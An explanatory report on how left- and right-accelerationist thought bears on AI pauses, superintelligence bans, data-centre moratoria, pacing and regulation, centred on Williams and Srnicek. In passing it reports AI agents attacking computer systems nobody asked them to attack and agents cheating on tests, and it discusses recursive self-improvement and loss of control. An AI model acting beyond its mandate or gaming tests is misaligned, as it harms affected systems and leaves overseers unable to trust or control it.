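# Left-accelerationist and right-wing accelerationist positions on AI regulation and development pauses

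## What accelerationism is and what calls to slow AI ask for

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic processes to transform society. Left-accelerationists want to take over the technology that capitalism has produced, redirect it and develop it further for a post-capitalist society, while right-wing accelerationists want capitalism and technology to develop free of political control. For years this was mostly a dispute among philosophers and bloggers, but calls to pause, ban or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made it a practical one. Those calls now come from members of the US Congress, AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies, and their demands differ considerably.

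### The history of the idea to 2013

Accounts of accelerationism usually begin with Karl Marx. In a speech on free trade in Brussels in January 1848, Marx argued that protective tariffs conserved the existing order, while free trade broke it up, sharpened the conflict between workers and owners, and so hastened a revolution. He said he supported free trade only for that reason. In much of the accelerationist writing that followed, critics of capitalism likewise back a capitalist process because of where they expect it to lead.

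The other text by Marx that accelerationists cite is the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in his notebooks of 1857 and 1858. It describes an industry in which machines do most of the work and workers mainly watch over them, so that wealth comes to depend less on hours of labour than on the general state of science. Marx expected this to undermine an economy that measures wealth in labour time. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian placed the passage first in their 2014 anthology, *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in *Radical Philosophy*. Marx never used the label himself, and later authors traced accelerationism back to him. Benjamin Noys, the movement's main critic, traced a different lineage through the Italian Futurists and the early Bolshevik enthusiasm for factory discipline.

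Left-wing and right-wing accelerationism both draw on French writing from the 1970s. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was for a country to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poorer countries to do, or to go further into the movement of the market. Going further also meant more of what they called deterritorialisation, in which markets dissolve customs and fixed attachments. "Not to withdraw from the process, but to go further", they wrote, and they took from Nietzsche the phrase about accelerating the process. Jean-François Lyotard wrote more bluntly in the same year that if capitalism perished, it would be through excess, never through a bad conscience.

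In the 1990s a group at the University of Warwick in England, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), read these French texts alongside cyberpunk fiction and rave culture. Its best-known member was the philosopher Nick Land. *A Marxist heresy?* points out that the setting had changed. Deleuze and Lyotard wrote in the aftermath of the revolt of May 1968, while the CCRU wrote when free-market politicians were insisting that no alternative existed. The group still claimed that capitalism, left unrestrained, would generate a force it could no longer control. Noys called the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Land later gave up the idea of a non-capitalist future and embraced the accumulation of capital for its own sake, against any institution that might correct it, above all the state.

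Noys named the tendency in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), and he meant the name as a criticism. Three years later Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted it in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, the founding text of the left wing. From about then, accelerationism had a left-wing and a right-wing camp with shared intellectual origins. The right-wing camp has since gained a second branch, a pro-technology movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc). *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates the movement's start to a May 2022 tweet. The left-wing camp has shrunk. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) observed that fewer and fewer people claim the accelerationist position in debate, that what remains of it on the left has grown more sober, and that the right-wing version has proved more durable.

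Violent far-right groups also use the word "accelerationism", to mean provoking social collapse through attacks that inflame conflict. Noys likens them to the Italian far-right militants of the 1970s, who hoped that violence would destabilise the state and bring on authoritarian rule. The rest of this report does not cover these groups, because their use of the word is separate from the dispute over AI.

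An old objection to left-wing accelerationism bears directly on that dispute. Williams and Srnicek wanted society to navigate as well as accelerate, and *A Marxist heresy?* replies that speeding up and steering are different things. Someone who cares mainly about steering might accept a slower pace in exchange for more control over direction, but someone who values speed itself has much less room to compromise. How much either would give up depends on the specific measure, because "slowing AI" is at least as vague as "acceleration".

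### A pause on training

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not quickly impose it on themselves, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

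The signatories of the letter, which did not lead to a moratorium, wrote that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. Companies could still have sold GPT-4 or anything weaker under the proposal. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. But the letter lacked detail that developers would have needed to follow it. It gave no way to measure "more powerful", so a laboratory could not have known in advance which training runs it covered, and it set a minimum length for the pause without a test for when to resume.

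Other authors have tried to supply the missing test. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the results of safety evaluations trigger the halt, and developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper offers four ways to make this stick:

- developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions;
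- a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who pause if any model fails;
- the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The halt could be much the same in all four, but the power to impose it moves from the companies to the state. People who mainly object to state power, or to corporate power, will probably care more about who holds that power than about how long the pause lasts.

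### A ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence forbids AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, whenever anyone might build it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no end date, but calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. By the institute's count, more than 134,000 people have signed it.

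A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would make the prohibition permanent, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The scope of such a law depends mostly on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower threshold than the usual meaning of the word. Systems below it would not be banned but would still be subject to the rest of the bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and would then require federal approval before deployment.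 A legislator could reasonably want the ban, the pause or the licensing system without wanting the other two.

### A moratorium on data centres

Large AI models are trained and run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. A data-centre moratorium stops the construction of new data centres. In the US, Sanders (2026) proposed one in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he put forward in March 2026 and announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to Gizmodo, those laws would have to include government review of AI systems before release, protection against higher electricity prices and policies to prevent job displacement.

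The moratorium would be a federal ban on building data centres. Companies could still train any model in the data centres they already run, and researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. The moratorium would also delay data centres intended only to run existing models for customers, which the 2023 letter would not have affected. It would therefore slow the most advanced systems only indirectly, while restricting the AI business more broadly than a pause on training would.

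Supporters do not always distinguish between pausing AI development and halting data centre construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. It also cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Both men were talking about slowing AI development on the condition that others did the same, so neither remark is support for a halt to construction in one country.

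### Agreed pacing

Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) by agreement among firms or states. The term became common through *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition deters every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace.

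The statement restricts nothing by itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts this among the statement's strengths, because people who think it too early to slow down can still sign. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and the signatories' own comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, spoke only of a "possible need" for coordination, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that the idea works only internationally and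 that a bad version could make things worse. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the ability to slow AI down, but only weak evidence that they want to slow it down today.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its operators' intentions, could do catastrophic damage.

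Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, he wants to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified. Training and technical progress would continue throughout. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that the United States does not lose its lead by slowing down.

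Amodei also explained why he saw no use in the 2023 pause. He wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he likened studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even a year or two more of such work could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is about timing, so it would equally support a pause today if a pause were the only way to gain that time. It also depends on his own judgement of how quickly safety research would advance.

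The main weakness of pacing is that its advocates have not agreed on what it means. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog noahpinion, defines it as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, and sees the main question as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines it as choosing the speed of development, which could mean going faster when security is good, and complains that nobody knows how to implement it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since outlined a law that would make pacing mandatory for companies and include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

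### Audits, licences and liability

Ordinary regulation imposes duties on the companies that build or release AI systems. It can delay a model, but it does not limit how capable models can become or set the pace of the field.

Audit and disclosure rules require a developer to test its models, publish what it finds or let outsiders check. Several US states have adopted such rules. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI, describes recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning. Under rules of this kind, a developer may train any model it likes as long as it meets the requirements.

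A licence is stricter, since a public body can refuse it. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*|

An essay from earlier in 2026 proposes regulating AI models the way aircraft are certified. The Decoder reports that under the proposal, qualified third parties would test models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk. If the agency kept refusing approval, it would in effect impose a pause, so the difference between licensing and a pause depends partly on how the regulator behaves. Governments can already restrict access to finished models by other means, such as export controls. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with such controls.

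Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred. Companies can build and release what they want, but they must pay for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei argues that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from such claims, and that liability alone will not make AI safe. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

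### Supporting one measure and opposing another

Since these measures act on different things, a person can back one and reject another without contradiction. Amodei supports audits, licences, liability and pacing, yet he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would accept one that bound everybody. The objection is fair, but the other two reasons would still apply to a universal pause, so Amodei's position is consistent even if one thinks it wrong. Leicht also treats pacing as a different proposal from a pause, and he considers halting and later resuming from a worse position a blunder.

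Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone who finds today's AI useful but expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable has reason to support the ban and oppose the data-centre moratorium, which would make today's AI scarcer. A resident worried about electricity bills might want the moratorium and have no opinion on superintelligence. Brief endorsements are harder to match to a policy. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* remarks that this reply commits him to no particular policy.

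The same holds for people who call themselves accelerationists. According to The New Atlantis, the founders of e/acc have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but reject fear as the guide to innovation. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, published by the writer Venkatesh Rao in September 2026, argues for pacing in accelerationist terms, with the summary line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

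## The left-accelerationist argument for taking over technology

Left-accelerationists worked out their main argument about a decade before the 2023 letter, while thinking about capitalism and automation in general. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek first set it out in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, a short text published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. Srnicek and Williams then turned it into a political programme in their book *Inventing the Future* (2015, revised 2016). They kept the ideas but mostly avoided the word "accelerationism", which had collected too many meanings by then.

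### The argument step by step

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capitalism once drove technology forward, but it now holds technology back, or at least narrows it to what pays.
2. Existing machines, networks and research have valuable uses that companies leave undeveloped because nobody would profit from them.
3. These systems operate on a global scale, and a left that keeps to local, immediate and defensive action cannot govern them.
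4. The left should therefore take the systems over, repurpose them, plan the economy with them and develop them further.

The idea that capitalism comes to hold technology back comes from Marx, who argued in an 1859 preface that a society's way of organising ownership and work eventually becomes a fetter on its power to produce. *A Marxist heresy?* describes this preface as the main inspiration for the accelerationism of the 2010s, whereas the French writers of the 1970s owed more to the *Communist Manifesto* and its picture of capitalism dissolving everything solid. Williams and Srnicek offered a few signs that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Companies were fighting over patents and monopolising ideas. People had once expected space travel but were getting slightly better consumer gadgets. The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that the working day would shrink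 to three hours, but work had instead spread into the rest of life.

This evidence is thin, because Williams and Srnicek did not measure how fast technology was developing or estimate how fast it might have developed under another system. The complaint about gadgets is also dated, since companies that are trying to build superintelligence do not lack ambition. But Williams and Srnicek hedged their claim, writing that capitalism constrains technology "or at least" directs it towards "needlessly narrow ends". The weaker claim fits AI much better, because a company can improve its models very quickly and still choose what to work on by what customers and investors will pay for.

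Williams and Srnicek call the claim about undeveloped uses a "wager" and do not try to prove it. They compare the unused potential of existing technology to pre-adaptations in biology, which are features that come to serve a new purpose when conditions change. Their historical examples come from economic planning. In the early 1970s the Chilean government built Project Cybersyn, a computer network for managing state-owned industry, and Soviet economists had tried something similar with cybernetics and linear programming in the 1950s and 1960s. Williams and Srnicek admit that both efforts failed, and they blame the political and technological limits of the time. Cybersyn is an odd example of repurposing, because the Chilean government designed it for planning from the start. It is evidence that socialists can use advanced computing, but little evidence that they could take over a system a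 company had built for profit. Whether they could do so with AI is a separate dispute.

Williams and Srnicek want the left to outgrow what they call "folk politics", a preference for the small and direct, such as protest camps, general assemblies and local cooperatives. Their book's main example is the Occupy movement of the early 2010s. A reviewer for the blog The Pensive Quill (2016) picks out their complaints that such movements "reduce politics to an ethical and individual struggle", insist on making it local, and imagine that better-behaved capitalists would be enough. Williams and Srnicek think these methods are too small in scale, because finance and supply chains cross borders and a protest camp that lasts a few weeks does not affect them. They also suspect that people can come to accept the comfort of marching and holding signs in place of winning.

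The same reviewer agrees with some of this but thinks Williams and Srnicek underestimate how varied the ideas in these movements were. That is a fair correction to their history of the left, but it does not really answer their claim about scale, because a movement can contain many ideas and still have no means of controlling a bank or a power grid. Williams and Srnicek said that direct action was insufficient, but they did not want to abolish protest. They called for an "ecology of organisations" in which different groups would use different methods.

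Williams and Srnicek took as their model an ideological enemy, the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market thinkers founded in 1947 that spent decades developing ideas that governments later took up. They wanted the left to build an equivalent, to bring the media closer to popular control, and to form a new kind of class power among people in scattered and insecure jobs. They added that all of this would take money.

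The last step in the argument is planning. Williams and Srnicek thought it naïve to expect people to create a new economy spontaneously after a revolution. The left would need to understand the existing economy in detail and model a different one, so they urged it to learn network analysis, agent-based modelling and big-data analytics. They knew that financial models had a poor reputation after the 2008 crash, but they blamed the crash on "illegitimate authority" rather than the mathematics. A socialist can defend AI in the same way, by blaming its owners for the harm it does. This defence works well for an economic model, which does nothing until somebody acts on it, but less well for AI agents, which can take actions that nobody asked for.

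### Speed and direction

Williams and Srnicek accuse Nick Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Under capitalism, they write, society may be moving fast, but only within limits that never change. They want an acceleration that is "also navigational", meaning that people would explore where technology could go and choose among the possibilities.

Physics has a distinction similar to the one Williams and Srnicek draw between speed and acceleration, though they do not mention it. A car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating, because its direction is changing. A company that made its advertising software twice as accurate every year would be an example of speed in Williams and Srnicek's terms. If the public could decide that the same engineers and computers should work on medicine or on planning public transport, that would be closer to what they call acceleration,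 even if the engineers made slower progress at first.

*A Marxist heresy?* finds the distinction unconvincing and says the argument depends on the word "repurposing". This seems right as a point about vocabulary, since someone who knew only the manifesto's account of repurposing would not guess that its supporters called themselves accelerationists. But speed also matters to Williams and Srnicek, who write that they want to "accelerate the process of technological evolution". They never say what should happen when speed and control conflict. They do describe navigational acceleration as the kind they consider essential, which suggests that they would give up some speed before they gave up the choice of direction.

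### Why left-accelerationists do not want to make things worse

People often mistakenly assume that all accelerationists want to make capitalism worse until it collapses. The idea has a respectable source in the passage where Noys coined the term, which the online archive Monoskop reproduces. There he called three earlier texts an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse. He summarised their reasoning as being that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should intensify capitalism: "the worse the better". That describes Lyotard reasonably well, but Noys published it three years before the manifesto appeared, so he could not have been describing Williams and Srnicek.

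"#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" argues that the material platform of present-day capitalism "does not need to be destroyed" and should serve common ends instead. It treats climate breakdown, austerity and mass unemployment as disasters to avert, never as useful pressure for change. It ends by warning that if the left fails to build a global post-capitalist society, the result will be a slow slide into "primitivism, perpetual crisis, and planetary ecological collapse".

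Marx's support for free trade as a way to hasten revolution is much closer to the popular idea of accelerationism than Williams and Srnicek's view is. A left-accelerationist who follows them has no reason to welcome mass layoffs or an AI disaster, or to oppose safety laws, in the hope that worsening conditions will start a revolution. Still, Williams and Srnicek are partly responsible for the confusion, because they adopted a name that a critic had invented for a view they did not hold.

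### The four demands of *Inventing the Future*

The manifesto contains a good deal of strategy but almost no policy. *Inventing the Future* makes four policy demands, which The Pensive Quill lists as full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and "the diminishment of the work ethic". Two years after the book first appeared, Srnicek (2017) restated them in plainer words in *Towards a Post-Work World*, a set of slides for a talk at the London School of Economics. The shorter week became a three-day weekend, and the weaker work ethic became "an ethic of play".

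Full automation means handing as much necessary work as possible to machines. Srnicek and Williams treat it as a goal, but accept that people may want to keep doing some jobs themselves, such as caring for others. They think capitalism automates too little in some places, because employers who can hire people cheaply have little reason to buy machines.

On its own, though, this demand would be a disaster for most workers. Nearly everyone who does not own a business or live on a pension depends on a wage. If machines did the work and nothing else changed, output might rise, but the proceeds would go to whoever owned the machines. Workers would also lose the power to strike, because employers would no longer need their labour. A writer for the P2P Foundation (2016), which promotes shared ownership and production, makes this objection from the left, arguing that automation will mainly make workers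 more insecure and easier to exploit as long as capital monopolises it. The writer also does not expect capitalism to automate itself out of existence, and predicts a deskilled workforce that depends on capital more than ever.

Williams and Srnicek had made a similar point in the manifesto, warning that automation, including the automation of "intellectual labour", would soon leave capitalism unable to maintain the living standards of even the former middle classes in rich countries. The objection therefore applies to automation on its own, but they demanded automation as part of a package.

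To deal with lost wages, the package includes a basic income, a regular state payment that people would receive whether or not they worked. Srnicek and Williams say it must be enough to live on, go to everyone, and add to public services rather than replace them. If the payment were too small, employers might cut wages and let the state make up the difference. An adequate payment would let people turn down bad jobs, so employers would have to pay more for dull or dangerous work or find machines to do it. The basic income would therefore encourage automation, which could in turn make a country richer and better able to afford a generous payment.

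A shorter working week shares out the work that remains, so that some people are not overworked while others have no job. It also makes labour scarcer, which gives workers more bargaining power. But people paid by the hour would earn less unless higher hourly wages or a basic income made up the loss, and output would fall unless machines did the work that people no longer did.

Although no government can legislate the work ethic away, it matters because it affects how people vote. Many people believe that income should be a reward for effort, and as long as most voters do, they are likely to resent paying those who do not work. A government could then cut the basic income at the first recession, after automation had already removed the jobs people would need to go back to.

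The order of events is therefore a serious problem for the programme. Companies can automate without anyone's permission, while the other three changes need elections, strikes or a shift in public opinion, which usually take longer. Srnicek and Williams knew they needed power as well as good demands, and called the book's last chapter "Building Power". Even so, none of the four demands concerns who owns the machines. A country could meet all of them and still leave its automated industries in private hands, with the population living on a payment that the owners had a strong incentive to reduce. The P2P Foundation's writer complains that the demands are "not nearly ambitious enough", and on ownership that seems correct. Williams and Srnicek were more radical in the manifesto, where they wanted the left to take hold of production, finance and logistics directly.

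### Noys's criticism and the question of control

Noys has raised the problem of control for more than ten years. His 2014 book *Malign Velocities* is largely a history of earlier enthusiasts for speed and machinery, and according to *A Marxist heresy?* he takes on Williams and Srnicek directly only in its conclusion. But the history still matters to his case. One chapter covers what he calls "communist accelerationism", the Bolsheviks' embrace of Taylorism, an American management method that broke factory work into small, timed tasks. The poet Aleksei Gastev celebrated the result as a kind of utopia. This is an awkward precedent for taking over capitalist technology, because the workers were still managed by the same method under a new government.

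The manifesto gives this criticism some support by approvingly quoting a 1918 passage in which Lenin says that socialism needs large-scale capitalist engineering and a state that holds tens of millions of people to "the strictest observance of a unified standard". But Williams and Srnicek firmly reject a return to the mid-century factory, which they say gave male workers security in exchange for a lifetime of boredom and relied on racism, sexism and colonies. They want the productive power of industry without its discipline, but do not explain how to separate the two.

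In a November 2025 preface to a new edition of the book, Noys credits accelerationists with questioning the fear of technology on parts of the left, but he thinks they mostly replaced it with love of technology. Neither attitude involves much study of what a given technology does or who runs it. He argues that across the movement as a whole, the old question of who controls the means of production threatens to disappear, leaving the "pseudo-solution of merging with technology".

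Noys also argues, drawing partly on Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's book *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), that accelerationists and their ecological critics both rely on myth where they should use reason. He thinks left-accelerationists, like right-wing ones, inherited this weakness from Nietzsche.

The charge of irrationalism is the weakest part of his case against Williams and Srnicek. They appeal to the Enlightenment and ask the left to learn statistics. They also say that nobody can predict exactly what a policy will do and that planners must work with ranges of probable outcomes, which is a fairly sober view of human powers. They hope that humanity will one day go beyond "our immediate bodily forms", but they don't propose merging with machines as a solution to anything.

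Williams and Srnicek also have a partial answer to Noys on control. They deny being techno-utopians and write that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". They want to speed technology up because they think the left needs it to win social conflicts, and they do not expect it to end those conflicts by itself. They define democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, and call for a "collectively controlled legitimate vertical authority" alongside looser networks. Control is therefore central to what they want, and Noys goes too far if he means that they forgot about it.

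His criticism is much stronger if he means that they never explained it. Williams and Srnicek decline to recommend any organisation. They say that voting, discussion and assemblies do not define democracy, and that secrecy and exclusion have a place in effective politics, but they do not say how the public would remove a planning authority that had stopped serving it. A government that claimed to be pursuing collective self-mastery could meet their definition without holding an election. This gap was already worrying when the subject was logistics and finance, and it is more worrying if the authority would also run the world's most capable AI systems.

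### What the argument implies about restraint

Williams and Srnicek did not discuss limits on AI research in their 2013 manifesto, so we can only infer how it applies to the current dispute. Srnicek's views on AI in 2026 are separate evidence and may differ from what the manifesto implies.

The argument gives a reason against halting AI capability as such. If technology has uses that only a different kind of society would develop, a halt would leave some of them undiscovered and delay the automation that could let people work less. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and the manifesto contains a competing one. Williams and Srnicek wanted people to avoid becoming slaves either to a tyrannical central power or to "a capricious emergent order beyond our control". They were writing about how to organise a society, not about AI, but anyone who values collective self-mastery has grounds for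 refusing to build a machine that nobody could control.

The argument is compatible with rules on who owns AI, what its developers work on and where employers may use it, since economic planning consists largely of such rules. A left-accelerationist could therefore support audits, licences and liability, but would probably think them too modest because they leave the companies in charge of what to build. An agreement on the pace of development would be open to the same objection if it were made by the companies themselves.

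A permanent ban on superintelligence is the hardest measure to reconcile with the manifesto, which ends with a call to open up the future. A temporary pause is easier to reconcile, because Williams and Srnicek say that the only test of a tactic is "whether it enables significant success or not". A pause would pass that test if a government used it to bring the laboratories under public control. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have done little to advance Williams and Srnicek's aims, since the signatories wanted better safety protocols and the same companies would have carried on afterwards.

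The data-centre moratorium only partly fits the argument. Sanders's version would put pressure on Congress to adopt the kind of rules the argument supports, on protecting jobs and reviewing AI systems, but it would also stop construction of the infrastructure that left-accelerationists hope to take over. A campaign only to keep one data centre out of one town looks like folk politics, whereas a national law or an international treaty does not.

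In the comments under the manifesto, an anonymous early reader asked how left-accelerationists regarded "slow science" and precautionary regulation, and suggested that democratic control over the direction of research mattered more than acceleration. Another commenter replied that going slowly would make sense if everybody did it, but that some people would carry on and privatise the technology, so the left had to move ahead of the corporations. Supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development now disagree along the same lines.

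Both the reply and the manifesto assume that the left can get ahead of the corporations. *A Marxist heresy?* asks how anyone could know whether a given acceleration is helping people move beyond capitalism or just helping capitalism expand. Williams and Srnicek do not offer a way to tell. If public control of AI is within reach, their argument supports developing the technology and taking it over. But if public control is decades away and very powerful AI is only a few years away, faster progress mostly benefits the present owners, and a person could accept every step of the argument and still want to slow AI down.

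## What left-accelerationists say about AI pauses, bans and rules

Left-accelerationists have said little publicly about pausing or banning AI. The fullest statement comes from Nick Srnicek, co-author of the 2013 manifesto, in The Blockchain Socialist's 2026 podcast interview *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*. The other relevant writer is Leigh Phillips, a pro-technology socialist who in September 2026 published a defence of people who warn about AI. His views resemble left-accelerationism in some ways, but he counts as a left-accelerationist only if he accepts the name.

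### Who still holds the view

Left-accelerationists have said little about AI pauses, bans and rules, partly because few people on the left have written about advanced AI as something that might work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has "largely refused to engage seriously with AI". It quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that the left had abdicated its part in discussing humanity's long-term future.

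Achiam has an obvious interest in people taking his employer's product seriously, but the article also gives examples from the left. The magazine n+1 called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest marketing feat, and the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". People who believe that have little reason to work out a position on superintelligence. The main exception in the article is Bernie Sanders, who it says stands apart from the rest of the left on the subject.

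Srnicek has the same complaint. When the host of The Blockchain Socialist said that he had not been able to discuss AI safety much with people on the left, Srnicek called this "a real problem". He thinks AI is a transformative technology that is here to stay, and that the left has no chance of changing its direction unless it joins the discussion.

It is unclear whether Srnicek still considers himself an accelerationist. The show notes for another podcast, Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, describe him as "closely associated with debates around accelerationism". He doesn't claim the label in the Blockchain Socialist interview, and he and Alex Williams were already avoiding it in 2015, but neither amounts to renouncing it. It is safest to describe him as a co-founder of left-accelerationism whose current views on AI can be compared with what he wrote then.

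He also speaks only for himself. He has written books with Williams and with Helen Hester (*After Work*), but that is no evidence that they share his opinion on an AI pause. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) and the design theorist Benjamin Bratton's older books are close to the tradition, but any position on a pause drawn from them would be the reader's inference.

### Srnicek's objection to a ban

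The podcast's host asked Srnicek about two proposals he was hearing from progressives: banning AI because it concentrates power, and slowing the building of data centres, largely for environmental reasons. Srnicek answered that many of the efforts at a ban were "political non-starters". He said a meaningful ban would need an agreement among competing companies and among competing countries, and he could not see that happening.

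Srnicek spoke of GPT-6 as a model still to come, so the interview took place before OpenAI released a model under that name in September 2026. He was therefore not responding to the Sanders and Casar bill of that month or to Amodei's call for pacing. The host also asked about banning AI in general, a much larger demand than banning superintelligence. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to quote Srnicek as an opponent of the bill.

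His objection is also purely practical. He does not say that a ban would be wrong, that it would hold back human progress or that AI's benefits are too great to forgo. Amodei, by comparison, calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Nothing Srnicek said in the interview commits him to opposing a ban if he came to believe that states could agree on one and enforce it.

As a practical objection, it is stronger against some proposals than others. Competing companies may well fail to agree on a halt, but a national law would bind every company in the country anyway. Competition between countries would remain. The Sanders and Casar bill takes some account of this, since it would direct the US government to seek international treaties. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, suggests these might be on a par with treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

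Governments signed those treaties while they were rivals, so rivalry alone doesn't make agreement impossible. But no government expected biological weapons to make its economy grow. States have more to lose by giving up advanced AI, and each would want good evidence that the others were keeping their word. Srnicek's pessimism is reasonable, but his argument doesn't show that a ban is "impossible", as he called it. Competition is also why some people, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, want an agreement.

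### Data-centre protests as bargaining power

Srnicek does not expect protesters to stop data centre construction either. He mentioned Maine, which he thought had just passed a law against data centres, and said the hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies) would build in Texas instead. The same argument would apply to any single state that refused data centres, whatever the details of Maine's law.

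Yet he values the protests, because they give local communities something to bargain with. Until a year or two earlier, as he tells it, towns and regions had competed for data centres by offering tax breaks and cheap access to energy, with little thought for what happened to electricity prices. They wanted to announce a billion-dollar investment, even if most of the money went to Nvidia for chips. Now that residents are objecting, a local government can attach conditions. Srnicek's examples are:

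- a guarantee that electricity prices will not rise;
- an upgrade to the local grid, at the company's expense;
- a certain share of new renewable energy;
- ordinary taxes, which can be a large source of revenue if the town has not already waived them.

The host asked whether the aim was therefore less to achieve a ban than to create room for negotiation, and Srnicek agreed that this was the best the protests could achieve. He is less critical of local campaigns here than readers of *Inventing the Future* might expect, given the book's harsh criticism of "folk politics". The two positions are compatible because he thinks a town can get a better deal on its electricity but still doesn't think it can govern the AI industry.

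A problem with his reasoning is that if a company can avoid a ban in Maine by building in Texas, it can avoid a demanding town the same way. The town's bargaining power depends on the company having few better places to go, so the protests work as leverage only when they are widespread.

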